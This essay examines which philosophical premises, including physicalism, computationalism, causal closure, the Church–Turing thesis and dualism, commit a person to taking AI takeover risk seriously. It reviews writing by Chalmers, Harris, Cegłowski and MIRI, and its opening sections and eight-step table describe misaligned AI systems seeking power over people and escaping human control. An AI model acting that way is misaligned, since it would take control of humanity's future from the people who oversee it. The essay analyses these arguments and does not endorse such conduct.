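# Which philosophical premises commit a person to taking AI takeover risk seriously

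## What the takeover claim says and what it means for premises to commit someone to it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces one root of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such machines could be disastrous, and government reports have since discussed the subject.

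Many people think the worry follows from a scientific picture in which the mind is physical, thinking is computation, and evolution produced both. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave a popular version of this argument in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He challenged his audience to find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are not near the peak of intelligence. He said that anyone who grants all three has to admit that people are building "some sort of god".

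Taking the risk seriously means thinking that takeover is likely enough, and matters enough, that it should change what one supports or does. A person can do that without expecting takeover to happen.

### What counts as takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He excludes cases in which a group of people uses AI to seize power over everyone else, and cases in which AI spreads into so many activities that people can no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. He also distinguishes several forms of disempowerment. People suffer domination if AI systems hold illegitimate power over what they do, incapacitation if they lose the means to build a decent daily life, and disenfranchisement if humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Takeover as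 defined above is lasting disenfranchisement, which people could suffer even if they kept their homes, food and friends.

Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply it to AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions they used to make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for both. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most people who use the phrase have in mind takeover by capable, misaligned systems, though they often leave "control" undefined. (A system is misaligned when what it pursues doesn't match what its makers or people in general want.)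 *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a scale of severity and persistence. "Deviation" is minor and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but still easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. Takeover is an active form of strict loss of control.

Misuse differs from takeover in that the harm serves a human's purpose rather than the AI's. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts imagined extinctions this way, by whether the intent to kill lies with a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. When a terrorist designs a pathogen with an AI system's help, the danger comes from the system's obedience. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues human goals, which can also end in catastrophe.

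An AI system that writes faulty control software for a power grid may kill people, but such an accident serves nobody's purpose, and people are still in charge once engineers find the fault. Bengio and colleagues class job loss as a systemic risk and report that economists disagree about its likely size. Job loss changes who earns what, but even very high unemployment would leave human governments, courts and owners making the decisions.

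Someone may reasonably care more about these harms than about takeover, but evidence for them is not evidence for takeover, because the two require different things to be true. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that the misuse and accident scenarios make different assumptions about AI's capabilities than the misaligned goals scenario does. The misaligned goals scenario typically assumes machines that match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks.

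### What it means to be committed

Premises commit a person to a conclusion most strictly when they entail it, meaning that they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A person who accepts such premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. Strong evidence is a weaker commitment. It makes the conclusion much more probable, and anyone who still doubts the conclusion should explain why. Sometimes a premise only removes one reason a person had for dismissing the conclusion.

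An example shows how weak this last kind of commitment can be. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that thinking requires a soul, and believes that takeover is impossible if it does. Her probability for takeover is then a tenth of what it would be if she didn't believe in souls, so becoming a physicalist would raise it tenfold. If she would put takeover at one in two without that belief, she goes from 5 per cent to 50 per cent and ought to be alarmed. If she would put it at one in ten thousand, she goes from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten thousand and may well carry on as before. Whether becoming a physicalist should alarm her therefore depends on her other beliefs.

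### Possible, feasible, likely

Arguments about takeover also shift between three claims of increasing strength. Something is possible in principle if it would break no law of nature, feasible if people could do it with resources they can get, and likely if it will probably happen.

Something can be possible in principle without being feasible, and feasible without being likely. In 1800, anyone who had watched a gull had proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible in principle. Building a flying machine became feasible only later, when there were engines with enough power for their weight and a way of steering. Feasibility didn't make every kind of aircraft likely to be widely used. People have built aircraft powered by a cyclist's legs, but nobody uses them for everyday travel. These distinctions are easy to miss because the word "can" covers all three. "Birds fly, so machines can fly"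 is sound if "can" means that physics allows it. "Machines can fly, so we should prepare for skies full of them" relies on a different meaning of "can", which the example of birds doesn't support.

The example doesn't support sceptics either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, used it against the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of such warnings. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) grants that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but says that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record, without looking at the physics and engineering, would have lost.

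Harris moves from the possibility of general intelligence in machines to its likelihood in a few sentences. He argues that brains show matter can produce general intelligence, so people will eventually build it into machines as long as they keep building smarter systems. He adds that intelligence is so valuable that people will keep going, and that any rate of progress is enough. It is plausible that people will keep going, but it is false that any rate of progress is enough. If each year's gain is half the gain of the year before, progress never stops, yet the total never reaches twice the first year's gain. Real progress in AI may look nothing like that, but showing this takes evidence from the record of AI research, which the physical nature of the brain cannot supply. Harris's three assumptions also don't establish that AI would take over. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned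 with risks from advanced technology, summarised them as grounds for the inevitability of superintelligent AI, and they support nothing beyond that. His claim that a small divergence between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us is a further premise, which he does not list among the three.

### Four terms

Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. On this view, two worlds that match in every physical detail cannot differ in what anyone thinks or feels.

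Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable computer could think. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that are systematically related to the world, reasoning as the transformation of those patterns, and purpose as control guided by the gap between a current state and a goal state. A physicalist can reject computationalism. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

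Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, regardless of the material they occur in. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance. A silicon system could be in pain if one of its states played that role.

Intelligence in the behavioural sense is the ability to produce effective results across many tasks, measured by outputs and not by inner experience. Chalmers stipulates this sense because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Superintelligence in this sense is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

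### The eight steps and the value premise

Chalmers notes that writing out the premises of a speculative argument shows what an opponent must deny and what follows from denying it. His own formal arguments go only as far as superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates, begins later, with the claim that advanced systems will become possible and financially feasible to build. The full argument, from the premise that the mind is physical to the conclusion that the risk is worth acting on, has eight steps and a value judgement.

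| Step | Claim | Support it needs (provisionally) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human intelligence is the work of a physical system | Physicalism, at least about intelligence, with help from neuroscience |
| 2 | A machine could in principle match it | Close to logic, given step 1, if any artificial physical system counts as a machine; computationalism if only digital computers count |
| 3 | People can and will build such machines | Empirical: engineering for "can", money and politics for "will" |
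| 4 | Machines will go far beyond human level | Empirical; the lack of a known ceiling shows only that it is possible |
| 5 | Some will pursue goals over long plans | Empirical, with some philosophy about what having a goal involves |
| 6 | Some of those goals will conflict with what people want | Philosophy for the possibility, evidence about AI training for the likelihood |
| 7 | Such systems will seek power over people | A disputed theoretical argument, and evidence about actual systems |
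| 8 | They will succeed, permanently | Empirical, and as much about human defences as about machines |
| Value | A risk of this size and probability deserves serious effort | A value judgement |

The move from step 1 to step 2 is mostly a matter of logic, but step 3 is not a purely philosophical claim. Chalmers qualifies his predictions with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. Someone who expects governments to ban the research therefore rejects step 3 without holding any unusual view about minds.

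The philosophical support for step 6 is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If true, it shows that a highly intelligent machine with dreadful goals is possible, but not how often training would produce one. The usual support for step 7 is instrumental convergence, the claim that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with most final goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that classic arguments for takeover need a strong version of this claim, on which a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue their aims to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. It concludes that arguments for the strong version "face significant obstacles". One difficulty is that if "power" means only the ability to achieve a range of goals,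 an AI devoted to human welfare would want it too.

The value premise differs from the others because no measurement could settle it. If each of the eight steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all eight are true is about 17 per cent. A person could find every step likely and takeover unlikely, and still think that a 17 per cent chance of losing the future justifies a great deal of effort. Another person who accepts the same probabilities might put people alive today first without making a factual mistake.

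### What Cegłowski's list leaves out

Cegłowski's *Superintelligence* (2016), the talk to which MIRI was replying, is a good test because its author concedes so much. It still finds new readers; Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it this June. Cegłowski begins with six premises that, he says, Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, which is proof of concept.
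2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, configuration of matter.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers still have plenty of room to become smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the time scales of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and would do so repeatedly.

He calls the first a simple observation and says most people can easily accept the second. He raises no objection to the third and fourth as he states them. Still, he finds the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions".

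Cegłowski's list covers the early steps of the eight better than the later ones. His premises about proof of concept and ordinary physics supply steps 1 and 2, and the other four concern how far and how fast machines could surpass people, which is step 4. He has no premise that people will build such a machine (step 3); the one about time scales begins with "if". The self-improvement premise assumes that an AI has goals of some sort, but gives no reason to think that they would conflict with human goals or that the AI would want power over people. In his conclusion, the machine can persuade people to give it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection, yet he has no premise about whether it would try (step 7) or whether people would give way permanently (step 8). He does go on to describe the view that an AI's values would not resemble ours without careful tuning, but he does not number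 it as a premise.

Several of Cegłowski's objections fall in this gap. Against the single-minded machine of step 6, he argues that complex minds probably have complex motives. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing video games, so intelligence need not bring ambition. He also argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, so being cleverer does not guarantee getting one's way. Other objections target the numbered premises. For instance, he doubts that a mind could keep improving the part of itself that makes it good at improving. A physicalist can consistently make these objections, whether or not they are good ones. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which defends the takeover claim, puts most emphasis on what Cegłowski's list covers least. Its key points are that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent AI would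 very likely act towards goals, that the goals would very likely be wrong, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Omissions like his are normal in this debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76 per cent rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, compared with 5 per cent of their forecasts. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, which would place most of their disagreement at step 3 or later in the eight-step chain. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the models had to infer the missing premises by assuming that speakers meant to be coherent.

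### Necessary and sufficient premises

A premise is necessary for a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be true without it, and sufficient if its truth alone guarantees the conclusion. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a log fire but far from sufficient. A person can reject a conclusion by rejecting any premise necessary for it. Accepting such a premise only rules out that way of rejecting the conclusion, which is the weakest of the commitments described above. The eight steps together are sufficient for takeover because the last step is takeover itself, but the first four are not sufficient even if all of them are certain.

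A premise can also be necessary to one argument for takeover without being necessary for takeover itself. Step 4 is an example. A very large number of machines no cleverer than a capable person, installed throughout armies and banks, might be able to do what a single superintelligence could, so someone who doubts superintelligence has answered one argument but may still face another. Physicalism is another example. Someone who believes in souls may hold that the soul supplies feeling and moral worth, but that a machine could plan, persuade and do engineering. That person rejects physicalism but accepts that machines could match human intelligence in the behavioural sense, and has the same reasons as any physicalist to ask what the machines would do with it.

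## Physicalism and the possibility of thinking machines

The first of the eight steps, the claim that a physical system produces human intelligence, usually rests on physicalism. The best-known argument for physicalism is about what makes bodies move, but one of that argument's premises is stronger support for the possibility of machines matching human intelligence than physicalism itself is.

### The causal argument for physicalism

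Suppose a woman sees rain and decides to pick up an umbrella. Her arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier brain activity. It seems that a physiologist who could trace all these causes would never find a gap that only a non-physical event could fill. Yet her decision surely played some part in moving her arm. The simplest way to accept both claims is to say that her decision was part of the brain activity.

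The philosopher David Papineau's version of this argument, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* restates, has three premises:

1. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, meaning one that either guarantees the event or fully fixes its chances.
2. Every mental event has physical effects.
3. The physical effects of mental causes do not all have a second, separate cause that would have been enough alone.

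He concludes that mental events are identical with physical events. Philosophers call the first premise causal closure. The second rules out minds that have no effect on the body. The third rules out every deliberate movement having two full causes, as a death does when two bullets strike the heart at once. As worded, the third premise allows a few such cases, so the conclusion also needs the reasonable assumption that mental causes are all of one kind.

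Alyssa Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, calls the argument empirical and reports that philosophers widely consider it the most compelling one for physicalism. The evidence for it is mostly evidence for closure. According to *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure*, defenders usually point to many confirming cases in physics and no disconfirming ones. These cases strongly support closure for stones and chemical reactions, but the support is less direct for brains, because nobody has tracked every cause of even one human decision, and a dualist can reply that brains are where an exception would turn up. Still, biologists have studied nerve cells for well over a century and found ordinary chemistry and electricity in them.

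Some philosophers suspect that the argument assumes its conclusion. Ney is replying to Justin Tiehen, who argued that it is circular at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* contains the related complaint that simply assuming closure rules out some dualists by stipulation. The force of these objections depends heavily on how closure is worded. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares five versions that are not equivalent. On the strongest, no physical effect has a non-physical cause, which makes the premise about double causes redundant. A dualist who accepted that version would concede nearly everything in dispute at the start.

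The argument covers only things that have physical effects. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* gives mathematical and moral facts as examples of things that arguably have none. Some dualists say that conscious experience has no physical effects either.

In a 2020 survey of university philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. Of the 7,685 people approached, 1,785 completed the questionnaire. Four in five respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, so the results are weak evidence of what philosophers elsewhere think. The public seems to be divided too. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports that laypeople who were asked the same questions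 about consciousness and digestion generally thought of digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argues from brains to machines by way of emulation, which he defines as simulating a system's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. In outline:

1. The human brain is a machine.
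2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. The third premise is nearly true by definition if intelligence means the ability to produce results, since an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour.

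The second premise is harder to establish. Chalmers derives it from the claims that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and that doing so is enough to emulate any machine. But a human brain contains roughly a hundred trillion trillion atoms. Storing a single byte for each would take a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives, and the simulation would also have to calculate how the atoms affect one another. Such a simulation may be physically possible, but that doesn't show that people will ever be able to run one. A practical emulation would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps neuron by neuron, and leave out finer detail. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether it would still behave like the original brain.

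Chalmers also cites steady progress in understanding and simulating biological machines. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what people will be able to do, but it makes the premise empirical. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He suspected that most neuroscientists thought popular timelines for brain emulation were too optimistic.

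Even if emulation is hopeless, AI might arrive another way. Chalmers lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as alternatives, and doubts only the last. He also allows for AI that is not a computer program, in answer to critics such as Penrose and J. R. Lucas. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build devices that use them too. John Searle objects that an emulation might have no mind, but this doesn't affect the argument as long as intelligence is defined by behaviour.

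### How far physicalism goes by itself

The blogger Andy Masley gives a clear everyday version of the inference in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. He thinks that current physics is almost certainly right or very nearly so, and that its laws allow only physical things to affect physical things. For practical purposes, anything non-physical might then as well not exist. This relies on the strongest form of closure, which isn't stated in the equations of physics. They describe how physical things affect one another, and concluding that nothing else ever affects physical things takes a further inference from experience.

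Masley then defines a machine as any physical system that takes in information and turns it into outputs according to rules, whether or not those rules involve chance. The brain fits this definition, so a machine that can do everything a brain can do is possible in principle.

He says the argument doesn't imply that the brain is a computer. He also says that fully mimicking a brain might be thousands of years away and require a science nobody can yet imagine, or it might happen tomorrow with current methods.

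His caution is justified, because his definition makes the conclusion easy to reach. If brains count as machines, then machines with human intelligence already exist. Given that people are intelligent, physicalism entails that some physical system has human intelligence, but a further argument is needed to show that an artificial system could have it. Suppose technicians assembled an exact copy of a living person, atom by atom. If physical causes fix the chances of everything a body does, the copy would have the same chances as the original of solving a given equation or persuading an official to cancel a fine. No law of nature forbids that arrangement of atoms, since the original is an example of it. Some philosophers hold that the copy's thoughts would not at first be about anything, because it would have no history of contact with the world, but that would make no difference to what it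 did.

Step 2, the claim that a machine could in principle match human intelligence, therefore holds for a physicalist who counts any artificial physical system as a machine. But the copy is made of flesh, so it provides no evidence about whether silicon could do the same. A physicalist can consistently think that intelligence depends on some feature of living chemistry that no digital computer could imitate. Masley tries to answer this objection by imagining chips that replace neurons one at a time, but he has to assume that a chip could do a neuron's job.

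The copy also doesn't show that people could build anything like it. Nobody knows how to make a star, for example, even though stars are wholly physical and the galaxy contains billions of them.

### Dualists who can accept thinking machines

The thought experiment of the copied person depends on causal closure, Papineau's first premise, and not on his conclusion that mental events are physical. If closure is true, physical causes determine what the copy's hands and mouth do, or at least how likely each movement is, whether or not its feelings are physical. Someone who accepts causal closure but rejects physicalism therefore has the same reason as a physicalist to accept step 2.

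Many property dualists are in this position. They hold that people are physical objects with some non-physical properties, usually those of conscious experience. A property dualist may believe that the painfulness of a burn is something more than the firing of nerve cells, and also that the firing is enough to make the hand pull away. Someone who believes both must either deny that the painfulness has physical effects or accept that the movement has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Many philosophers find both options odd, but neither implies that a machine would be less capable.

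Physicalism isn't necessary for taking AI takeover risk seriously. Chalmers, for example, says he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, and he takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. He writes on his website, in *Papers on AI and computation*, that the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well". He lists an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines among the potential dangers of such an explosion, and he argues that even a small chance of it happening makes it worth asking how to influence the outcome.

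Interactive dualism, associated with Descartes, is a bigger obstacle. Interactive dualists believe that non-physical mental events change what the brain does, so they reject closure. If they are right, an atom-by-atom copy of a person might do nothing. But Chalmers points out that people might be able to emulate the non-physical processes or create them artificially. For instance, if a soul nudged neurons in a regular pattern, an engineer who had recorded enough of the nudges could write a program to supply them. To reject step 2, an interactive dualist must also believe that non-physical processes are indispensable to intelligent behaviour and that no artificial system could reproduce what they contribute. Chalmers sees little evidence for a dualism this strong, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. The PhilPapers figures don't show how many philosophers hold this strong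 form, because "non-physicalism" also covers property dualists.

The woman in the earlier example was 90 per cent sure that thinking requires a soul, and she assumed that takeover was impossible if it does. Suppose she comes to think that, if people have souls, there is only a one in three chance that the soul contributes something to behaviour that no machine could reproduce. Her probability that souls rule out takeover then falls from 90 per cent to 30. If she gives takeover a one in two chance when souls don't rule it out, her overall probability of takeover rises from 5 per cent to 35, even though she believes in souls as firmly as before.

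She would also have to ask whether the soul supplies the capacities that matter here. Chalmers observes that people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science or creating weapons.

### The Catholic Church on AI and human control

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, rejects physicalism and also expresses concern about AI. It says that the human person "transcends the material world through the soul", to which the intellect and free will belong. It describes spirit and matter as forming a single nature, so its view is not Cartesian. It says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think".

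They acknowledge that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass people's, and that it can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. They add that its capacity to make some choices autonomously raises fundamental questions about human safety. Some of the limits they describe concern the present, as when they say that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. They also believe that its logical and mathematical framework imposes inherent limitations, which is closer to an objection in principle. But a limit on understanding wouldn't obviously prevent AI from planning or persuading.

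*Antiqua et Nova* is more reserved about superintelligence. It reports that some people fear superintelligence "could one day eclipse the human person" and that others welcome the prospect, but it doesn't endorse the fear. It uses the phrase "existential risk" for autonomous weapons, which Pope Francis had sought to ban (Christian Today, *Vatican sees dangers in AI*, 2025). It also describes AI as "an extension of human power" (United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*), which fits misuse better than takeover.

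Pope Leo XIV went further in some respects in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented in May 2026. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes his statement that human beings always transcend "any possible technical simulation". This covers future machines as well as present ones, but his reason is that people are called to a life of relationship and self-giving, which does not rule out a machine being skilled at engineering. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes his call for AI to be "disarmed" so that it does not become "an instrument of domination, exclusion or death". He warns that autonomous weapons make war less subject to human control. Molly Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026) adds that he was talking about a pause in AI long before the public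 alarm of September 2026.

These warnings are about losing control of AI in war and about people using it to dominate others, not about AI systems seizing power for themselves, so Chalmers is the clearer example of a non-physicalist who takes superintelligence seriously. But a Catholic who accepts everything quoted here could fear takeover without contradiction, because *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI can think but grants that it can pursue goals and make decisions in ways its makers did not foresee.

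## Computationalism: whether a computer can do what a brain does

An atom-by-atom copy of a person would be made of flesh, but the machines people worry about are digital computers. Physicalism leaves open whether a digital computer could do what a brain does. Computationalists think it could, because they take thinking to be a form of computation. People often confuse this view with two weaker claims, which need much less support.

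The strongest claim is that the brain is a computer. A weaker claim is that a computer could simulate the brain. This could be true even if the brain isn't a computer, since meteorologists simulate storms without assuming that storms compute anything. The weakest claim is that a computer could match the brain's results by other means, as a pocket calculator does long division without imitating how a person does it.

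Step 2, the claim that a machine could in principle match human intelligence, requires only that a computer could get the same results as a brain. If the brain is a computer, another computer could get those results by running the same computation. A good enough simulation of a brain would get them too. But a computer might match the results even if nobody could ever simulate a brain. Someone who objects to step 2 therefore has to show that no program could plan, persuade or do science as well as people do, not just that brains aren't computers.

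### The Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of calculating by a fixed procedure. Turing imagined a device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they capture the everyday idea, so that a Turing machine could work out anything a clerk could with pencil, paper, unlimited patience and a fixed set of instructions. An ordinary laptop with enough memory could do the same. The claim is a thesis and not a theorem because "fixed procedure" is an informal notion.

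The Church–Turing thesis is about what clerks can compute by following instructions, and a brain may do things that no instructions capture. The thesis therefore doesn't show that computers can do whatever brains can do, though writers sometimes cite it as if it did. The argument depends on a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, on which a Turing machine could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Chalmers relies on something like it in his emulation argument when he says that people can simulate microscopic processes arbitrarily closely.

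The physical version is an empirical claim about the laws of nature. In its favour, physicists predict what matter does by calculation, and they have yet to find a real system whose behaviour no Turing machine could approximate. A computer can handle chance by calculating the odds and drawing random numbers. Continuous quantities seem harder to handle, because a computer stores only a limited number of decimal places, but the brain's own noise presumably swamps the thousandth decimal place of a voltage. Still, physics is incomplete, and a future theory might include processes that no Turing machine could approximate, as Penrose expects.

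If the physical thesis is true, and physical causes fix the chances of everything a brain does, then a digital computer could in principle behave as a person does by simulating a brain, whether or not the brain is itself a computer. But the thesis doesn't limit how long the simulation would take, and it could be too slow for the machine to threaten anyone.

### Silicon in place of neurons

Philosophers call a capacity multiply realizable if systems made of quite different materials can have it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give sorting as an example. There are many methods for sorting a list, and brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people could carry them out. Sorting is an easy case because only the input and output matter. Intelligence in the behavioural sense is also a matter of outputs, which is a reason,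 though not proof, to expect that more than one material would do. Some materials may still be unsuitable, just as steel and brass make good corkscrews but butter doesn't, so whether silicon would do remains a question.

Masley borrows a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips to argue that a computer can do what a brain does. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a patient's brain with a chip that sends the same signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one at a time, until all 86 billion or so are gone. Since no replacement changes the patient's behaviour, the patient ends up with a brain made of chips and the same abilities. Philosophers mostly use the thought experiment to ask whether the patient would still be conscious, but step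 2 depends only on the patient's behaviour.

The main weakness is in the first operation. Besides sending pulses, a neuron releases and absorbs chemicals, responds to hormones, grows new connections and switches genes on and off during learning. A chip that only sent pulses might leave the patient unable to form memories, but one that did everything a neuron does would have to manufacture chemicals, and would be closer to an artificial cell than to a computer. Anyone who assumes that a suitable chip could exist has assumed most of the conclusion.

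A defender can avoid this trouble by imagining that the whole brain is replaced at once. The chemistry inside the skull would then matter only for its effect on the nerves and glands that connect the brain to the body, and a computer could calculate that effect without making any chemicals. But this works only if the chemistry is computable, which already follows from the physical Church–Turing thesis. The thought experiment illustrates that thesis but adds no evidence for it.

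### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that people can do something no computer can comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unproved. A logician who knows the rules can write down such a statement, which amounts to a claim that it cannot itself be proved from them. A computer that proves theorems follows formal rules, so there is a true statement that it cannot prove. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true. He concluded that, because this holds for every machine, the mathematician is not a machine. Penrose later developed the argument.

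The usual reply is that the mathematician knows less than Lucas supposed. The mathematician can prove only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that too. When the rules are complicated, nobody can just see that they are consistent. If Lucas were a machine, his rules would presumably be too long for him to write out and check, so he would have the same limitation without being able to identify the statement he couldn't prove. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not limit inconsistent reasoners in this way.

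Even if Lucas were right, his argument would only slightly weaken step 2. A computer that cannot prove one peculiar statement about itself might still do almost all the mathematics people do, and it might also design weapons and win arguments.

### Skill and complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts don't follow rules. In his view, a good driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for, and memorising every rule wouldn't make a beginner an expert. AI researchers at the time were trying to write down the rules of intelligent thought, and Dreyfus predicted that they would fail.

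He was largely right about that programme. But, as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works in some other way, such as through networks of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are artificial networks of that general kind. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the network plays chess or translates Finnish well, without writing rules for either task. The computer running the network still follows rules for multiplying and adding, but those are not rules about chess. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to one way of programming a computer. He also thought that skill depends on having a body, which may be a fair point about driving or carpentry but is less convincing about writing software.

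Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more sweeping objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically well enough to run them on a computer. Complex systems change how they work over time, depend heavily on their surroundings and don't settle into repeating patterns. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning fails for the same reason. A program learns from samples of past behaviour, but a complex system goes on to do things those samples don't represent.

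Step 2 doesn't require anyone to predict a particular person's conversation a year ahead, which Landgrebe and Smith are surely right to say nobody will do. Two exact copies of a person would also begin to behave differently within minutes, and neither would be less clever for it. A simulated brain would only have to behave as some brain might. Engineers also needn't model the brain at all. When chess programs overtook the grandmasters, nobody had equations for how grandmasters choose their moves. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about learning is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any program that relies on past data. But people can test trained systems to find out how well they perform in unfamiliar situations.

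Step 2 could be true even if no digital computer could match people, because engineers might build devices that use the same non-algorithmic processes as the brain, as Chalmers replied to Penrose. Computationalism is therefore sufficient for step 2 but not necessary. But AI companies build digital computers, and if Penrose were right that those can never match people, engineers would have to start again with physics that nobody yet understands. That would still be a reason to doubt step 3, the claim that people can and will build such machines, at least for a long time.

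### The "Ingenia Theorem"

A computer might also be able to match a brain in principle but take too long. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop running a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same laptop about forty trillion years.

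Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models by the limit they allege. Some critics hold that human-level language is impossible to compute, others that computing it would take too long, and others that no system could learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprising number of objections are about learning, even when they sound more fundamental. He places the philosopher Jerry Fodor among the critics who think the computation would take too long. Fodor argued that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out which facts a change affects, and the general version of that problem is intractable. But nobody claims that people always solve it either, so a machine could match them without always solving it.

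Van Rooij and colleagues make the most ambitious argument about learning. They accept computationalism for the sake of argument, and so accept that some program behaves as people do, but they deny that anyone could find it. They quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Their argument therefore disputes step 3.

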